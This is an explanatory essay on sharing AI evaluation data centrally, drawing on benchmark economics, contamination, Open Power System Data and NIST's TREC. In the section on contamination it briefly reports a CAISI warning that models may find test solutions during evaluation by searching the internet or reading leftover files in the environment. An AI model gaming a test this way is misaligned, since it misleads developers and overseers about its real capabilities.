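# Shared evaluation datasets for AI: does providing them centrally reduce duplicated work across developers?

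## Public goods, test data and duplicated work

The companies that make the most capable AI models, known as *frontier developers*, constantly test their models for largely the same abilities, such as writing software, doing mathematics, answering scientific questions and refusing dangerous requests. Each of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, needs good questions, correct answers and a reliable way of marking, all of which take skilled people a long time to prepare. If three companies prepare much the same test, two of them could have avoided that work by using a copy of the third's.

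Economists would call it *central provision* when one body collects, checks, documents and maintains data that many users would otherwise prepare separately. This should remove *duplicated work*, the effort those users spend producing substantially the same thing. Researchers who model electricity systems have made this case for their own input data through the Open Power System Data project. AI tests are more awkward because the companies using the data are also the companies being tested.

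### What goes into a test

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adds that a community of researchers typically chooses the set as its shared framework for comparison. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), a guide from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation" and notes that others call it a "benchmark". A benchmark's *evaluation dataset* includes the tasks, reference answers and grading material, but not the code that runs it.

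An invented item shows the parts:

- Task: "A firm borrows €250,000 at 4% a year, with interest added monthly, and repays nothing. What does it owe after three years?"
- Reference answer: €281,817.97.
- Grading rule: accept any amount within one euro of the reference answer, in any number format.

The first draft of this test item took a minute to write, but it is ambiguous. One reviewer divides 4% by twelve and gets the reference answer, while another treats 4% as the effective annual rate and gets €281,216.00. The author has to add the word "nominal" and send the item for review again. The draft failed the standard in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that two experts in the field, working independently, should reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes. The article also recommends writing a full reference solution for each task, to prove that the task can be solved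 and that the grader accepts a correct solution.

Graders need checking as much as questions do, because a faulty grader can lead a developer to badly misjudge its own model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that nobody could reproduce certain tasks exactly. The score rose to 95% after the bugs were fixed and the model ran in a less restrictive software setup.

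Pay for writing and annotating test cases varies widely. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes it as often precarious gig work with low and unstable pay. Questions that the best models still get wrong cost more, because few people can write them. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) studied over 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals doing AI training and evaluation tasks through the platform micro1. Most earned more per hour than in their main jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter. The data come from a company that supplies this kind of labour, but the direction of the result is easy to believe. It means that the hardest questions, which are the most useful part of a test, are also the most expensive for developers to duplicate.

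Providing a dataset centrally reduces duplicated checking only if the provider checks the data. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, argue that a central repository can review quality, number the versions and withdraw bad data, but their own examples show how much depends on someone doing this work. A widely used dataset of German bank customers had scrambled or wrong descriptions for eight variables. A researcher donated a corrected version in 2019, but by then the 1994 original had spread through the literature. Several versions of the classic iris flower dataset circulated for years with different measurements, so published scores on it are not necessarily comparable.

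### Why too few people pay for shared things

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is *non-rival* if one person's use leaves no less for others, and *non-excludable* if nobody can keep others from using it. A *public good* has both properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* sets out the four combinations with examples like these:

| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves no less for others |
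|---|---|---|
| Owner can exclude outsiders | Private good: food | Club good: a film in a cinema |
| Nobody can exclude outsiders | Common-pool resource: fish stocks | Public good: national defence |

Markets tend to undersupply public goods because of the free-rider problem. The encyclopedia's worked example shows how this happens, here with two AI companies in place of its two people. Each company values a new test at 100, and the test costs 150 to make. It is worth making, since its combined value to them is 200. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If one pays alone, it loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each company therefore does better by not paying, whether the other pays (a gain of 100 instead of 25) or doesn't (0 instead of a loss of 50), so neither pays and the test isn't made.

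Esposito and Zhang apply the same reasoning to benchmarks with a single parameter, α, the share of a benchmark's social value that its maker captures. Regulators, business customers and the public also gain from a valid test but mostly do not pay for it, so α is below one. A planner acting for society would keep spending until one more euro produced only one more euro of social value. A private maker stops when one more euro brings *the maker* only one euro. If α is 0.2, the next euro at that point would still produce five euros of social value. The model implies that private makers spend too little because it assumes α is below one, but it does not measure the size of the shortfall.

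People share more than this logic predicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, total contributions in laboratory versions of the game typically reach 40% to 60% of the level that would be best for the group, though they decline as players repeat the game. Companies may also have selfish reasons to share. *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026) suggests that a firm that publishes its internal tests gains recognition and learns which AI systems do best at the tasks it cares about.

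But the standard argument is about undersupply, which is a different failure from duplicated work. If each company in the example instead valued the test at 200, each would be willing to pay the full 150 by itself. If each can keep the result in-house, both may do so, spending 300 in total on what 150 would have bought. This waste comes from secrecy, because each company can exclude its rivals, rather than from free-riding. Frontier developers are probably closer to this second case for abilities that sell products, such as coding, and closer to the free-rider case for tests that mostly benefit the public.

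That leaves *club goods*, which many people can share without using them up but whose providers can exclude outsiders. Technology and law can change whether a good belongs in this class. Anyone with a receiver could once listen to a radio broadcast, but digital technology lets broadcasters exclude people who have not paid. A test changes class even more easily, because moving the same questions from a public website to a server with a list of approved users makes it a club good.

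### A test wears out when the tested see it

Test data looks like a public good by the usual criteria, since copying it costs almost nothing and ten companies can run the same thousand questions at once without interfering with each other. But a test measures a model's ability only if the answers are unfamiliar to it. Unlike electricity consumption figures, which remain useful after a model has used them, an exam is spoiled once a language model has trained on it, at least as a test of that model.

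*Contamination* occurs when exposure to test questions or answers, in training or during the test, makes a model's score overstate its ability. Developers train models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, and *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that public test sets get into those collections by accident as well as by intent. One user who posts the questions with worked solutions can therefore contaminate the models of companies that did nothing wrong.

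A model may also find the solution while taking the test, which is easier to overlook. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) warns that models may do this by searching the internet or by reading files left in the test environment, such as the code histories in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Using a benchmark newer than the model does not prevent this.

A published test is like a fish stock in that nobody can be kept from using it, and some kinds of use leave less for everyone else. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes benchmarks as non-rival in use but "subtractable in maintenance", because without upkeep they become contaminated as developers train models on them.

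Tests also lose value when everybody behaves well. *Saturation* is the point at which a benchmark no longer reliably separates the best models. The loan question above was saturated on the day of its invention, since any current frontier model would answer it correctly. Esposito and Zhang combine both kinds of loss in one expression for how well an item tells models apart:

$$d = \phi(\theta - c)\,(1 - z)$$

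Here θ is the item's difficulty, c is the capability of the best models, and φ is a function that peaks when the two are equal. An item does not distinguish between models if it is far below the frontier or so hard that every model fails it. The exposure z runs from 0, for an item that developers and models cannot anticipate, to 1. An item of ideal difficulty with an exposure of 0.8 keeps a fifth of its power. As c rises, the maker has to keep replacing easy items with harder ones, which need scarcer experts. A central body would therefore have to keep funding a test after paying for the first version.

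The obvious remedy for exposure is a *held-out set* of test items that the developers of the tested models never receive. The idea is old. In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt writes that the rule in statistics was to lock test sets in a vault, but that machine learning researchers put them on the internet.

Some evidence suggests that a test can remain reliable under heavy use if people see only their scores. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) studied over one hundred Kaggle competitions. Entrants repeatedly measured their progress on one holdout set, while a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Systems tuned to the quirks of the first set should have scored worse on the second, but the researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The competitions predate today's language models, so the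 result is weak evidence about training on leaked questions, but it does suggest that repeated scoring is a much smaller problem than disclosure.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* that keeping test sets private had limited impact on saturation, while a benchmark's age and scale predicted it strongly. This makes sense because models get better at mathematics whether or not they have seen a particular test.

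Secrecy can also make errors in a test harder to find. The International Network notes that keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk of contamination, and on the same checklist advises evaluators to inspect test items by hand where possible. Outsiders mostly can't do this with a held-out set, so errors like the ambiguous interest rate may survive longer. Esposito and Zhang propose a compromise in which the maker hides the live questions but publishes its methods, its experts' credentials and its checks for contamination. Outsiders would still have to take the individual questions on trust.

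### Four things to share

"Sharing a test" can mean several arrangements, and they save different work.

A body can share the questions and answers themselves, which spares users the most expensive work of writing the questions and having experts review them. Each developer can also run the test whenever it likes and study every failure. However, all the exposure problems apply.

A central provider can share the code for running evaluations. A *harness* is software that presents test tasks to a model, runs its answers and scores them. Every developer needs one, and much of the work is dull and easy to get wrong, such as querying models, handling errors and keeping logs. The International Network recommends common frameworks partly because they reduce the mistakes that come with homemade code. A harness that contains no test questions can be shared without revealing answers, so it is much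 more like an ordinary public good than test data is. Even within a single company, where there are no rival developers, Anthropic tried several arrangements and found that dedicated teams worked best for the core infrastructure, while product teams and subject experts contributed most of the tasks.

A body can share test results so that companies and researchers can look up how a model did instead of paying to run the test again. A percentage alone is not much use for this. The International Network asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and all relevant settings, because without them later readers may be unable to interpret or reproduce a score. Full logs are even more useful, but they contain the questions, so publishing them can expose a test that its owner has kept offline.

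A body can also offer testing as a service, keeping the questions and returning only scores. In July 2026 NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, announced a voluntary programme that does this, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. It tests models on data that their developers cannot see, starting with image and video tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* quotes the agency as offering "common data, metrics and scoring".

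A service spares developers from writing, reviewing and running tests, which in theory is the largest saving of the four. It also requires more trust, because someone has to run a secret test on an unreleased model. A *secure enclave*, a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents its operator cannot read, could in principle protect both. But a developer in the middle of training wants to know which questions its model got wrong and why, perhaps several times a day. If the service returns only a score, the developer will probably keep building its own tests, even with an enclave.

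## Open Power System Data: the argument for preparing electricity data once

The electricity researchers who argue for central provision build computer models of power systems to answer questions such as how much storage Germany would need if wind and sun supplied most of its electricity. Many of these models start from today's system, so they need the same basic facts: which power stations exist, how much electricity each country used each hour, and how much its wind and solar plants produced.

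A lot of this information is free online in Europe, but preparing it takes a long time. In *Open Power System Data*, Hirth and Schlecht (2016) explain why they helped set up the platform of that name. They recall that one of them spent the first year of a PhD collecting data, work that many people had already done and many more would have to repeat.

### One clean copy for everyone

Wiese, Schlecht and colleagues (2018), in *Open Power System Data*, the platform's main paper, turn this experience into a general argument:

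1. The data is public but scattered. Ministries, grid operators and statistical offices each publish their own files, often in inconsistent formats and with poor documentation, gaps and obvious errors.
2. Many modelling teams clean these files in parallel, and they start again whenever new data comes out, which is at least once a year.
3. Most models need largely the same inputs, so one team can do the cleaning for all of them.
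4. The clean copy is a public good that lowers the total cost of energy research.

The size of the saving depends heavily on how many teams repeat the work. In Open Power System Data's *Background and history*, the founders give an informal estimate of "dozens, if not hundreds" of teams in Europe.

Wiese and colleagues also expect shared data to improve research, because users can pool what they know about faults in the data and readers can trace where a number came from. Two studies may disagree about storage only because they started from different demand figures, and a common dataset rules out that cause.

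Four German institutions began work on Open Power System Data in August 2015 with funding from the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy. The platform went online in late 2016, and its files are free.

### What the team did to the data

By 2018 the platform offered five data packages:

| Package | Contents | Work already done for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional power plants | Nuclear, coal, gas, oil and hydro plants in Germany and other European countries | Merging two official German lists and putting all countries into one classification |
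| Renewable power plants | Plant lists for five countries, with more than 1.8 million entries for Germany | Aligning names and marking implausible entries |
| National generation capacity | Installed capacity by technology in 39 countries | Compiling over 1,500 annual statistics from 29 sources |
| Time series | Demand, prices, and wind and solar output in 35 countries, mostly by the hour | Downloading the files, aligning the clocks and filling short gaps |
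| Weather data | A program that fetches wind, sunshine and temperature data from a NASA dataset | Selecting the variables that modellers need and converting the file format |

The time series are the clearest example of why the cleaning takes so long. One German grid operator, Amprion, let users download everything in a single file, while TenneT supplied one file per month and the Polish operator PSE one per day. Three years of daily files means about 1,100 downloads, which is tedious for a researcher who can't write a program to fetch them.

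The team also had to make the time stamps consistent. Local time skips an hour in March and repeats one in October. Hirth and Schlecht found that some sources ignored the change, some doubled the hour, and others labelled the two hours "3a" and "3b". The team converted every time stamp to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which has no summer time. For example, when the clocks go back in Berlin, 02:30 occurs twice, and the two readings become 00:30 and 01:30 UTC.

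Most models also need a complete year, so the team filled gaps of up to two hours by drawing a straight line between the values on either side. If demand was 50 gigawatts (GW) before a two-hour gap and 56 GW after it, the filled values are 52 and 54 GW. A marker identifies the filled values. The team left longer gaps empty because a straight line through half a day would miss the evening peak.

Other faults were stranger. One source left out the 24th hour of every day. Another started each year on a Monday, so a year could be missing its first few days. Some official lists recorded rooftop solar installations at several gigawatts each, the output of several large nuclear reactors.

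Some disagreements between sources have no obvious correction. Sources put France's installed capacity in 2015 at between 105 GW and 129 GW, with especially large differences for renewables. The team listed the competing figures in adjacent columns and let users choose.

The platform also includes the programs that produced each package. A modeller who disagrees with how the team filled gaps in the data can change that step and keep the rest, rather than starting from the beginning.

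### How much a shared copy saves

Wiese and colleagues do not put a figure on the saving, but their argument translates into a short formula:

$$\text{saving} = s \cdot n \cdot c - (C + n \cdot a)$$

Here n is the number of users, c is what each would spend doing the work alone, and s is the share of that work, from 0 to 1, that the central version replaces. C is what it takes to produce the central version, and a is what each user spends adopting it, for example on reading the documentation and converting files to fit a model.

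Suppose, using invented figures, that 11 teams would each spend $400,000 working alone, that the central version costs $800,000, and that each team spends $40,000 to adopt it. The shared version then costs $1.24 million in total. If it replaces all of the teams' separate work, they avoid spending $4.4 million, for a net saving of $3.16 million. If it replaces only a quarter of that work, they avoid spending $1.1 million, and the project loses $140,000. The project breaks even when s, the share of work replaced, is about 0.28.

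So the result depends heavily on how similar the users' needs are. A team that studies one city gets little from national demand figures. A team that distrusts the central copy and rechecks every number also has a low s, even if the copy is perfect.

Each team can ignore C when deciding whether to use the platform, because the funder pays it. At an s of 0.25, a team avoids $100,000 of work by spending $40,000 on adoption, so it gains $60,000 and should use the platform. All eleven teams would do this, but their combined gain of $660,000 would be less than the $800,000 that the funder spent. Heavy use of a free platform therefore shows that users find it worth adopting, but not that it saves money overall.

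More users can make up for a low s, since the saving is positive when n(sc − a) is larger than C. With these figures, three users are enough if the central version replaces everything, but fourteen are needed if it replaces only a quarter. At a quarter, a research field with a hundred teams would save $5.2 million, while an industry with five companies would lose $500,000.

The formula covers one edition of a dataset, and both c and C must be counted again for each update. Old electricity data remains useful for studying past years, but a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified has a short useful life, so its maker has less time to recover C. The formula also counts only labour, so it leaves out the benefit of more reliable studies and the harm from a mistake that many studies share.

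### Plenty of use, but no count of hours

The platform found users quickly. The team reported about 7,000 unique visitors a month and at least four academic publications within four months of going online, in a forum update to its case study for Frictionless Data, a project that sets standards for packaging data. Wiese and colleagues count around 100,000 unique visitors in 2017 and 26 publications by late 2018, 12 of them in journals listed in the main citation indexes. By 2019, more than 40 academic publications had cited the platform, according to Hirth in a statement from the Hertie School, the Berlin university where he teaches.

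These numbers measure use and are weak evidence of hours saved. A hundred thousand visitors is far more than the number of modelling teams in Europe, so most visits cannot represent a team that would otherwise have cleaned the data itself. Publication counts are a better measure, but still a rough one. Open Power System Data's *Publications featuring data by OPSD*, a list that stops in 2019, includes the platform's own paper and a study of cyberattacks on the energy sector. Several researchers appear on more than one paper, and they would have needed to prepare the data only once even without the platform.

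Citation counts can also miss savings. The documentation of PyPSA-Eur, an open model of the European energy system, lists the platform's 2019 and 2020 files under *Data Sources* as the model's source for electricity demand. Everyone who runs the model with its standard data benefits from the cleaning, even if they have never heard of the platform.

The best later measurement is *Umfrage zu Open Science in der Energiesystemanalyse* (2021), a survey by Projektträger Jülich, an agency that manages research funding for the German government. In late 2020, 154 people who build or use energy models completed it. Of these, 110 named open datasets that they used. Open Power System Data got the most mentions, with 34, and the official platform from which it takes much of its data got 13. Asked about the advantages of open data in general, 104 of the 154 agreed that it was cheaper or more efficient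 in the long run, and a few wrote in that it prevented duplicated work.

This is decent evidence that the platform became a standard source in its field. But the agency recruited respondents partly through the mailing list of the Open Energy Modelling Initiative, a group that promotes open data. It also asked for opinions about efficiency but didn't ask how long tasks took. A proper measurement would compare the hours similar teams spent on data with and without the platform.

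A rough calculation suggests that whether the project saved work overall depends on the missing number. If ten teams each saved three months, they saved two and a half years of work in total, and a two-year project at four institutions may well have taken more than that. With fifty teams, the total rises to twelve and a half years, and the project probably saved more work than it took. Given how many modellers named the platform in 2020, the higher figure seems more plausible, but this is a guess.

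### The risks of relying on one version

Wiese and colleagues discuss three risks of preparing data centrally. The most obvious is that one error could spread into many studies. When twenty teams clean the data separately, they probably make more mistakes in total, but the mistakes differ, so a strange result in one study stands out. If all twenty use the same faulty file, their results agree and nobody has a reason to check the file for errors.

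The team's remedy is to publish its programs and mark every value it deliberately changed, so that users can check where mistakes are most likely. Wiese and colleagues report that users do this and send detailed feedback. Errors still got through, however. The version history of Open Power System Data's *Data Package Time series* (2020) records a correction to German wind generation data on 5 June 2019, three weeks after the previous release. Researchers can use the dated versions to find out whether an older study used the uncorrected file, but they have to check this themselves.

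Central provision can also bias which sources researchers use. If a platform picks one of several official figures, that figure will appear in far more studies than its merits justify. The remedy is to offer competing sources side by side, as with the French capacity figures.

The differences can be large even for basic data such as demand. Open Power System Data takes much of its data from the Transparency Platform of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. *The ENTSO-E Transparency Platform* (Hirth, Mühlenpfordt and Bulkeley, 2018) compared the platform's demand figures for 2015 and 2016 with two other official sources and found that its figure for Austria was about 20% lower. ENTSO-E explained that the figure covered only one operator's control area and left out the railways and large factories that generate their own power. Open Power System Data used to include demand from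 two ENTSO-E sources, which would have alerted users to such a discrepancy. The 2020 release of the time series takes demand figures only from the Transparency Platform, so users can no longer compare sources within the dataset.

The remaining risk is that researchers use fewer methods. Teams that prepare data separately will fill gaps and detect outliers in different ways, and this variety is lost when they all use one central file. In the Jülich survey, 41 of 154 respondents agreed that too much uniformity, or "monoculture", was a disadvantage of open data.

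Wiese and colleagues respond by changing the data as little as possible. They fill only short gaps, mark improbable values where they cannot correct them, and let users make the final changes. This protects variety but saves less work, because each user has to make the decisions that the team leaves open. In the formula, this lowers s. A central provider cannot fully avoid this trade-off, but publishing the programs reduces it, since users who are happy with the standard treatment can accept it and the others can change a few lines.

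### Free to view, but not always free to reuse

Hirth (2019), in *Open data for electricity modeling*, argues that people in Europe are often not allowed to use a file that a grid operator has put on its website. EU law gives anyone who makes a substantial investment in obtaining, checking or presenting a database an exclusive right to copy substantial parts of it or make them available to the public. This "sui generis database right" arises automatically, and downloading counts as copying. German law has an exception for non-commercial research, but it allows researchers to publish no more than 15% of a database, and paid studies by universities probably count as commercial. Hirth concludes that modellers likely break the law quite regularly, mostly without knowing it.

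Negotiating permission is another job that a central body could do once for everyone. The team asked its sources to let it republish their data under a Creative Commons licence, which allows anyone to reuse and share it. Some agreed, but others declined or did not answer. The team decided that separating the freely licensed data from the rest was too impractical, so the collection as a whole has no open licence.

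Hirth and Schlecht reported in November 2016 that four German grid operators had agreed to open licensing after a full year of meetings and emails. But when Hirth reviewed the terms of the main data sources three years later, he found that the four operators offered no data licence. PyPSA-Eur's documentation lists the licence of the platform's demand data as "unknown". For a company with cautious lawyers, this uncertainty makes the data harder to adopt and may rule out using it at all.

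### Who pays for the next update?

Cleaning data does little for an academic career. Wiese and colleagues write that everyone agrees the work is essential, but that funding for it is hard to get and journal articles about it are even harder to publish. In the Jülich survey, many of the 95 respondents who did not always share their data openly complained that the effort brings no scientific credit, although the most common obstacle was that the data came partly from confidential or commercial sources.

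The team prepared for the risk that the project would fade when its funding ended, as academic projects often do. Anyone may take over its programs, hosting costs less per month than a cup of coffee, and a contract with the issuer of its permanent identifiers requires the team to keep the data available. In 2018 Wiese and colleagues wrote that they were "unlikely" to fail to secure a continuation beyond 2020.

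The second phase of funding ran from January 2018 to December 2020, and the team promised new releases of every package at least once a year. Open Power System Data's download page, *Data Platform*, shows that all five packages were last released between August and October 2020. The time-series code has not changed since 6 October 2020, according to the repository's *time series* entry on ecosyste.ms. A separate heating package, listed on the platform as a contribution, was updated in 2023. Open Power System Data still describes itself on its home page as "actively maintained (current funding until 2020)".

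The precautions kept the old files online but did not produce new ones. Open programs and cheap hosting make it easier to continue, but someone still has to adapt the programs when a source changes its format.

Researchers who need recent data have gone back to preparing it themselves. *Modelling reliability under deep decarbonisation of the European electricity grid* (2025) needed hourly demand for 2022, two years after the platform's series ends. It used ENTSO-E figures, kept the 36 countries with more than 8,700 of the year's 8,760 hours, and filled the missing hours by linear interpolation. For *A Multimodal Dataset for Large Language Model Applications in the Energy Domain* (2026), another team downloaded ENTSO-E data, converted the files, harmonised time steps and units, and removed duplicates. Two examples cannot show how common this is, but the platform was supposed to make this kind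 of work unnecessary.

Preparing the data probably takes less work now, though. ENTSO-E's platform has collected data from across Europe in one place since 2015. Hirth and colleagues found that the repeated hour in October no longer seemed to be a systematic problem there, although only about a third of countries had complete demand data for 2015 and 2016. When the original publishers improve their files, c falls for everyone, and further central cleaning saves less work.

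Language models may lower c much further. In *Automated Extraction of Techno-Economic Data from 76,000 Energy System Studies*, Gorres, Göpfert and colleagues (2026) worked on different inputs, such as the cost, efficiency and lifetime of each technology. They write that research groups still frequently duplicate the work of collecting these numbers, sometimes within a single group. Using small language models, their software extracted 3.2 million values from the literature, and they share the resulting database.

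In the worked example, if automation cut the cost of doing the work alone from $400,000 to $40,000, a team would gain nothing from a shared copy that costs $40,000 to adopt, unless adoption also became cheaper. Checking is harder to automate. For example, some of the "lifetimes" the software collected for coal plants were actually estimates of how long a country's coal reserves would last.

### What the argument relies on

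Besides enough users with similar needs and someone to pay for upkeep, the argument for central provision depends on three conditions:

1. The data describes a world that does not react to publication. Germany's electricity demand at noon on a day in 2019 stays the same however many people download it. Fresh market data is different, since the EU made companies publish it partly to reduce insider trading, and news of a broken power station can move prices. Open Power System Data mostly avoids this complication by concentrating on long historical series.
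2. The sources are already public, partly because the law requires it. An EU regulation from 2013 lists 49 kinds of data that companies must publish through ENTSO-E's platform. The team therefore had to find and clean the data, and sometimes argue about licences, but it rarely had to persuade a company to reveal a secret. Where no such duty exists, the argument has less to work with: 112 of the 154 respondents in the Jülich survey said that the really interesting data often has no open licence.
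3. Users lose little when others have the same data. Two researchers can start from identical demand figures and still publish different findings. Even here some rivalry exists, and one respondent to the survey wrote that cleaned data is a research advantage. Electricity traders have more to lose, because they can profit from knowing something that others do not, and the platform's team does not count them among its main users.

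## The Text REtrieval Conference: a public body that supplies test data

Many companies that build search engines have tested their systems on data from the same public source, even though they compete more directly than electricity modellers do. That source is the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST has run since 1992. Each year, NIST gives research teams the same documents and queries, marks their results, and then publishes the material for anyone to reuse.

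Before TREC, a shortage of test data held the field back. The largest collection in common use had about 12,000 documents, according to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010). In the late 1980s the computer scientist Gerard Salton tried to persuade DIALOG, a commercial search service, to adopt his statistical methods, but the company was reluctant because nobody had tested them on large collections. A few researchers had larger proprietary collections, but outsiders could not check their results.

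DARPA, the US military's research agency, then paid NIST to build a collection of about 750,000 documents for one of its own programmes. Donna Harman, who led the work, proposed sharing the collection with all researchers and holding a competition. Twenty-five groups took part in the first round, according to Harman's *Overview of TREC-1* (1993).

### How a yearly round works

The evaluation dataset for a search test consists of documents, queries, and judgments of which documents answer which query. TREC has run many tasks, from web search to spam filtering, but a typical round goes like this:

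1. Around March, the organisers release the documents.
2. In May or June they release the queries. For TREC's original main task, NIST's assessors wrote 50 new ones, as UMBC's *Test Collections*, a set of university lecture slides, explains.
3. By August, each team runs its own system and sends NIST a ranked list of up to 1,000 documents for each query.
4. NIST combines the top results from many lists, and paid assessors judge them. For many tasks the assessors are former intelligence analysts.
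5. In October the teams receive the judgments and their scores, and in November they meet to discuss what worked.
6. The following February, NIST puts the queries and judgments online for everyone else.

The organisers also handle legal problems once for all the teams. DARPA paid for the right to distribute some of the first documents, which came from private sources such as newspapers. Privacy law made it hard to share real email for the spam task, so the organisers used messages that had become public during the investigation of the energy company Enron.

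### Pooling

Judging every document for every query would be impractical. The 1999 collection, TREC-8, has about 525,000 documents and 50 queries, so assessors would have to make about 26 million judgments. At one a minute, a single assessor would need more than 200 years of full-time work.

TREC's solution is *pooling*, which Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen proposed in 1975. Assessors judge only the documents that at least one system ranked near the top, and the scoring treats the rest as irrelevant.

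Suppose three systems answer the query "effects of wind farms on birds", and NIST pools the top three documents from each:

| System | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Document 12 | Document 47 | Document 80 |
| B | Document 47 | Document 33 | Document 12 |
| C | Document 65 | Document 47 | Document 91 |

The lists have nine entries in total, but they overlap, so the pool contains six documents: 12, 33, 47, 65, 80 and 91. An assessor reads these six, without knowing which system found them, and decides that 12, 33 and 47 are relevant. System B therefore gets three out of three, A gets two and C gets one.

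The real pools were much deeper. For TREC-8, NIST took the top 100 documents for each query from 71 of the 129 sets of results that teams had submitted. If none of those documents had overlapped, assessors would have had to make 355,000 judgments. They made 86,830, according to Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*. At one judgment a minute, that would take about 1,450 hours.

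A company working alone could not easily have made the same collection, because a good pool needs results from different kinds of systems, each of which finds documents that the others miss. Providing the collection centrally therefore improved the data as well as saving teams the work of preparing it.

### Why contamination did little harm

TREC's teams received the full text of the queries and ran the test on their own computers. This would be risky with a language-model benchmark, but TREC's teams had little opportunity to train on the answers because the queries were new and the assessors began judging only after the teams had submitted their results. A team could still have a person search by hand, but TREC allowed this and labelled the results "manual".

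A 2005 experiment suggests that old answers helped little with new material. That year TREC reused 50 old queries with a new set of documents. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) describes an entry that openly exploited the earlier relevance judgments. For each query, the system took the 250 terms that occurred most often in the documents already judged relevant, then adjusted their weights to get the best score on the old collection. It scored 0.90 on that collection for mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents are ranked higher. On the new documents it scored 0.27, only slightly above the median entry.

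Using new queries each year keeps developers from tuning their systems to the test before that year's round. Once the judgments are public, anyone can tune a system to them, and Rowe and colleagues note that researchers use several collections partly to avoid this. AILuminate, a current safety benchmark, uses hidden test prompts instead.

The protection also costs money every year, since each new set of queries needs new judgments. TREC could afford this because most people can tell whether a newspaper article is about wind farms and birds. When TREC added a genomics task, the organiser needed a separate grant to pay subject experts. New questions for frontier models usually require such experts too.

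### Relevant documents that no system found

Pooling misses any relevant document that no pooled system ranked highly. Suppose document 58 in the wind-farm example is relevant, but systems A, B and C all missed it. A year later, system D returns documents 58, 47 and 33. All three are relevant, but D scores only two out of three because the published judgments treat 58 as irrelevant. D looks worse than B though it is equally good, and it may have lost the point because it works in a new way.

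The 2005 entry that exploited old judgments contributed about 405 relevant documents that no other team had found. Buckley and colleagues calculated that its score would have fallen from 0.266 to 0.202 if NIST had left it out of the pool. They also found that the problem grows with the size of the collection, because in a very large one, documents containing the query's own words fill the top of every list and push out relevant documents that use different words. Deeper pools would help, but they need more assessors.

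Search systems based on neural networks made this a serious concern, because they can match documents by meaning rather than by shared words. Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues point out in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) that most test collections predate these systems. A collection pooled only from older systems, especially with a shallow pool, might therefore be unfair to neural systems.

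Voorhees and colleagues tested this on TREC-8. They ran three neural systems and two conventional ones on the 1999 queries, then had assessors judge 3,842 previously unjudged documents from these systems and from old entries that NIST had not pooled. Only 158 were relevant, and no system had found more than 23 of them, less than one for every two queries. Adding the new judgments barely changed the ranking of the systems. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.99, where 1 means an identical order and −1 a reversed one.

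That is impressive for a test more than twenty years old, but TREC-8 was one of the most expensive collections NIST built. Manual searches alone had supplied 1,131 of its 4,728 known relevant documents. Two of the three neural systems also did worse than a standard keyword method, partly because their developers had trained them on a different collection, so stronger systems might have found more. The result shows that a carefully made public test can last a long time, but it is weaker evidence that cheaper ones will.

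### Was it worth the money?

In 2008 NIST hired RTI International, a non-profit research institute, to assess TREC's economic impact. In RTI's report, Rowe and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on the programme between 1991 and 2009 brought US search researchers $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits. The lower figure covers only the organisations that answered a survey, while the higher one extrapolates to others based on their research spending. Both figures discount costs and benefits by 7% a year.

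RTI advertised the survey on the mailing lists of TREC and a professional society for search researchers. It received 404 responses and used the 93 from people who said they worked for US organisations. Of these, 61 were at universities, 28 at companies and 4 at other research laboratories.

The usual way to evaluate NIST programmes is to ask users how much labour and material they saved. RTI considered this but dropped it because researchers could not say what they would have spent without TREC. Some would have chosen different research.

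RTI instead used a bidding game. It asked each organisation whether TREC had contributed at least a certain sum to its research, then raised the sum after a "yes" and lowered it after a "no". The opening sum was half the cost of the organisation's search researchers over all the years it had used TREC, plus a membership fee for a data consortium. RTI valued a researcher at about $146,000 a year, so the opening sum for a company with ten researchers and five years of use would be about $3.7 million plus the fee.

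Follow-up interviews showed that companies and universities had answered different questions. Companies had mostly added up the labour they would have needed to reach the same quality on the same schedule, while academics had mostly thought of the time they would have wasted on poor data or on ideas that others had already tried. Most universities could not have afforded to build large collections, so their cost of doing the work alone (c in the saving formula from the electricity case) is close to zero, even if TREC greatly improved their research.

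Avoided duplication is therefore mainly a company benefit. Companies account for $90 million of the $105 million in benefits that respondents reported, before discounting.

There are good reasons to distrust the exact ratio:

- The opening sum may have influenced the answers, as RTI acknowledges. A company that said "yes" once had already credited TREC with half its search research payroll.
- Just before asking for a value, the survey listed four ways in which the organisation might have been worse off without TREC.
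- The respondents were mostly TREC's own users. Of the 93, 91 had used its test collections.
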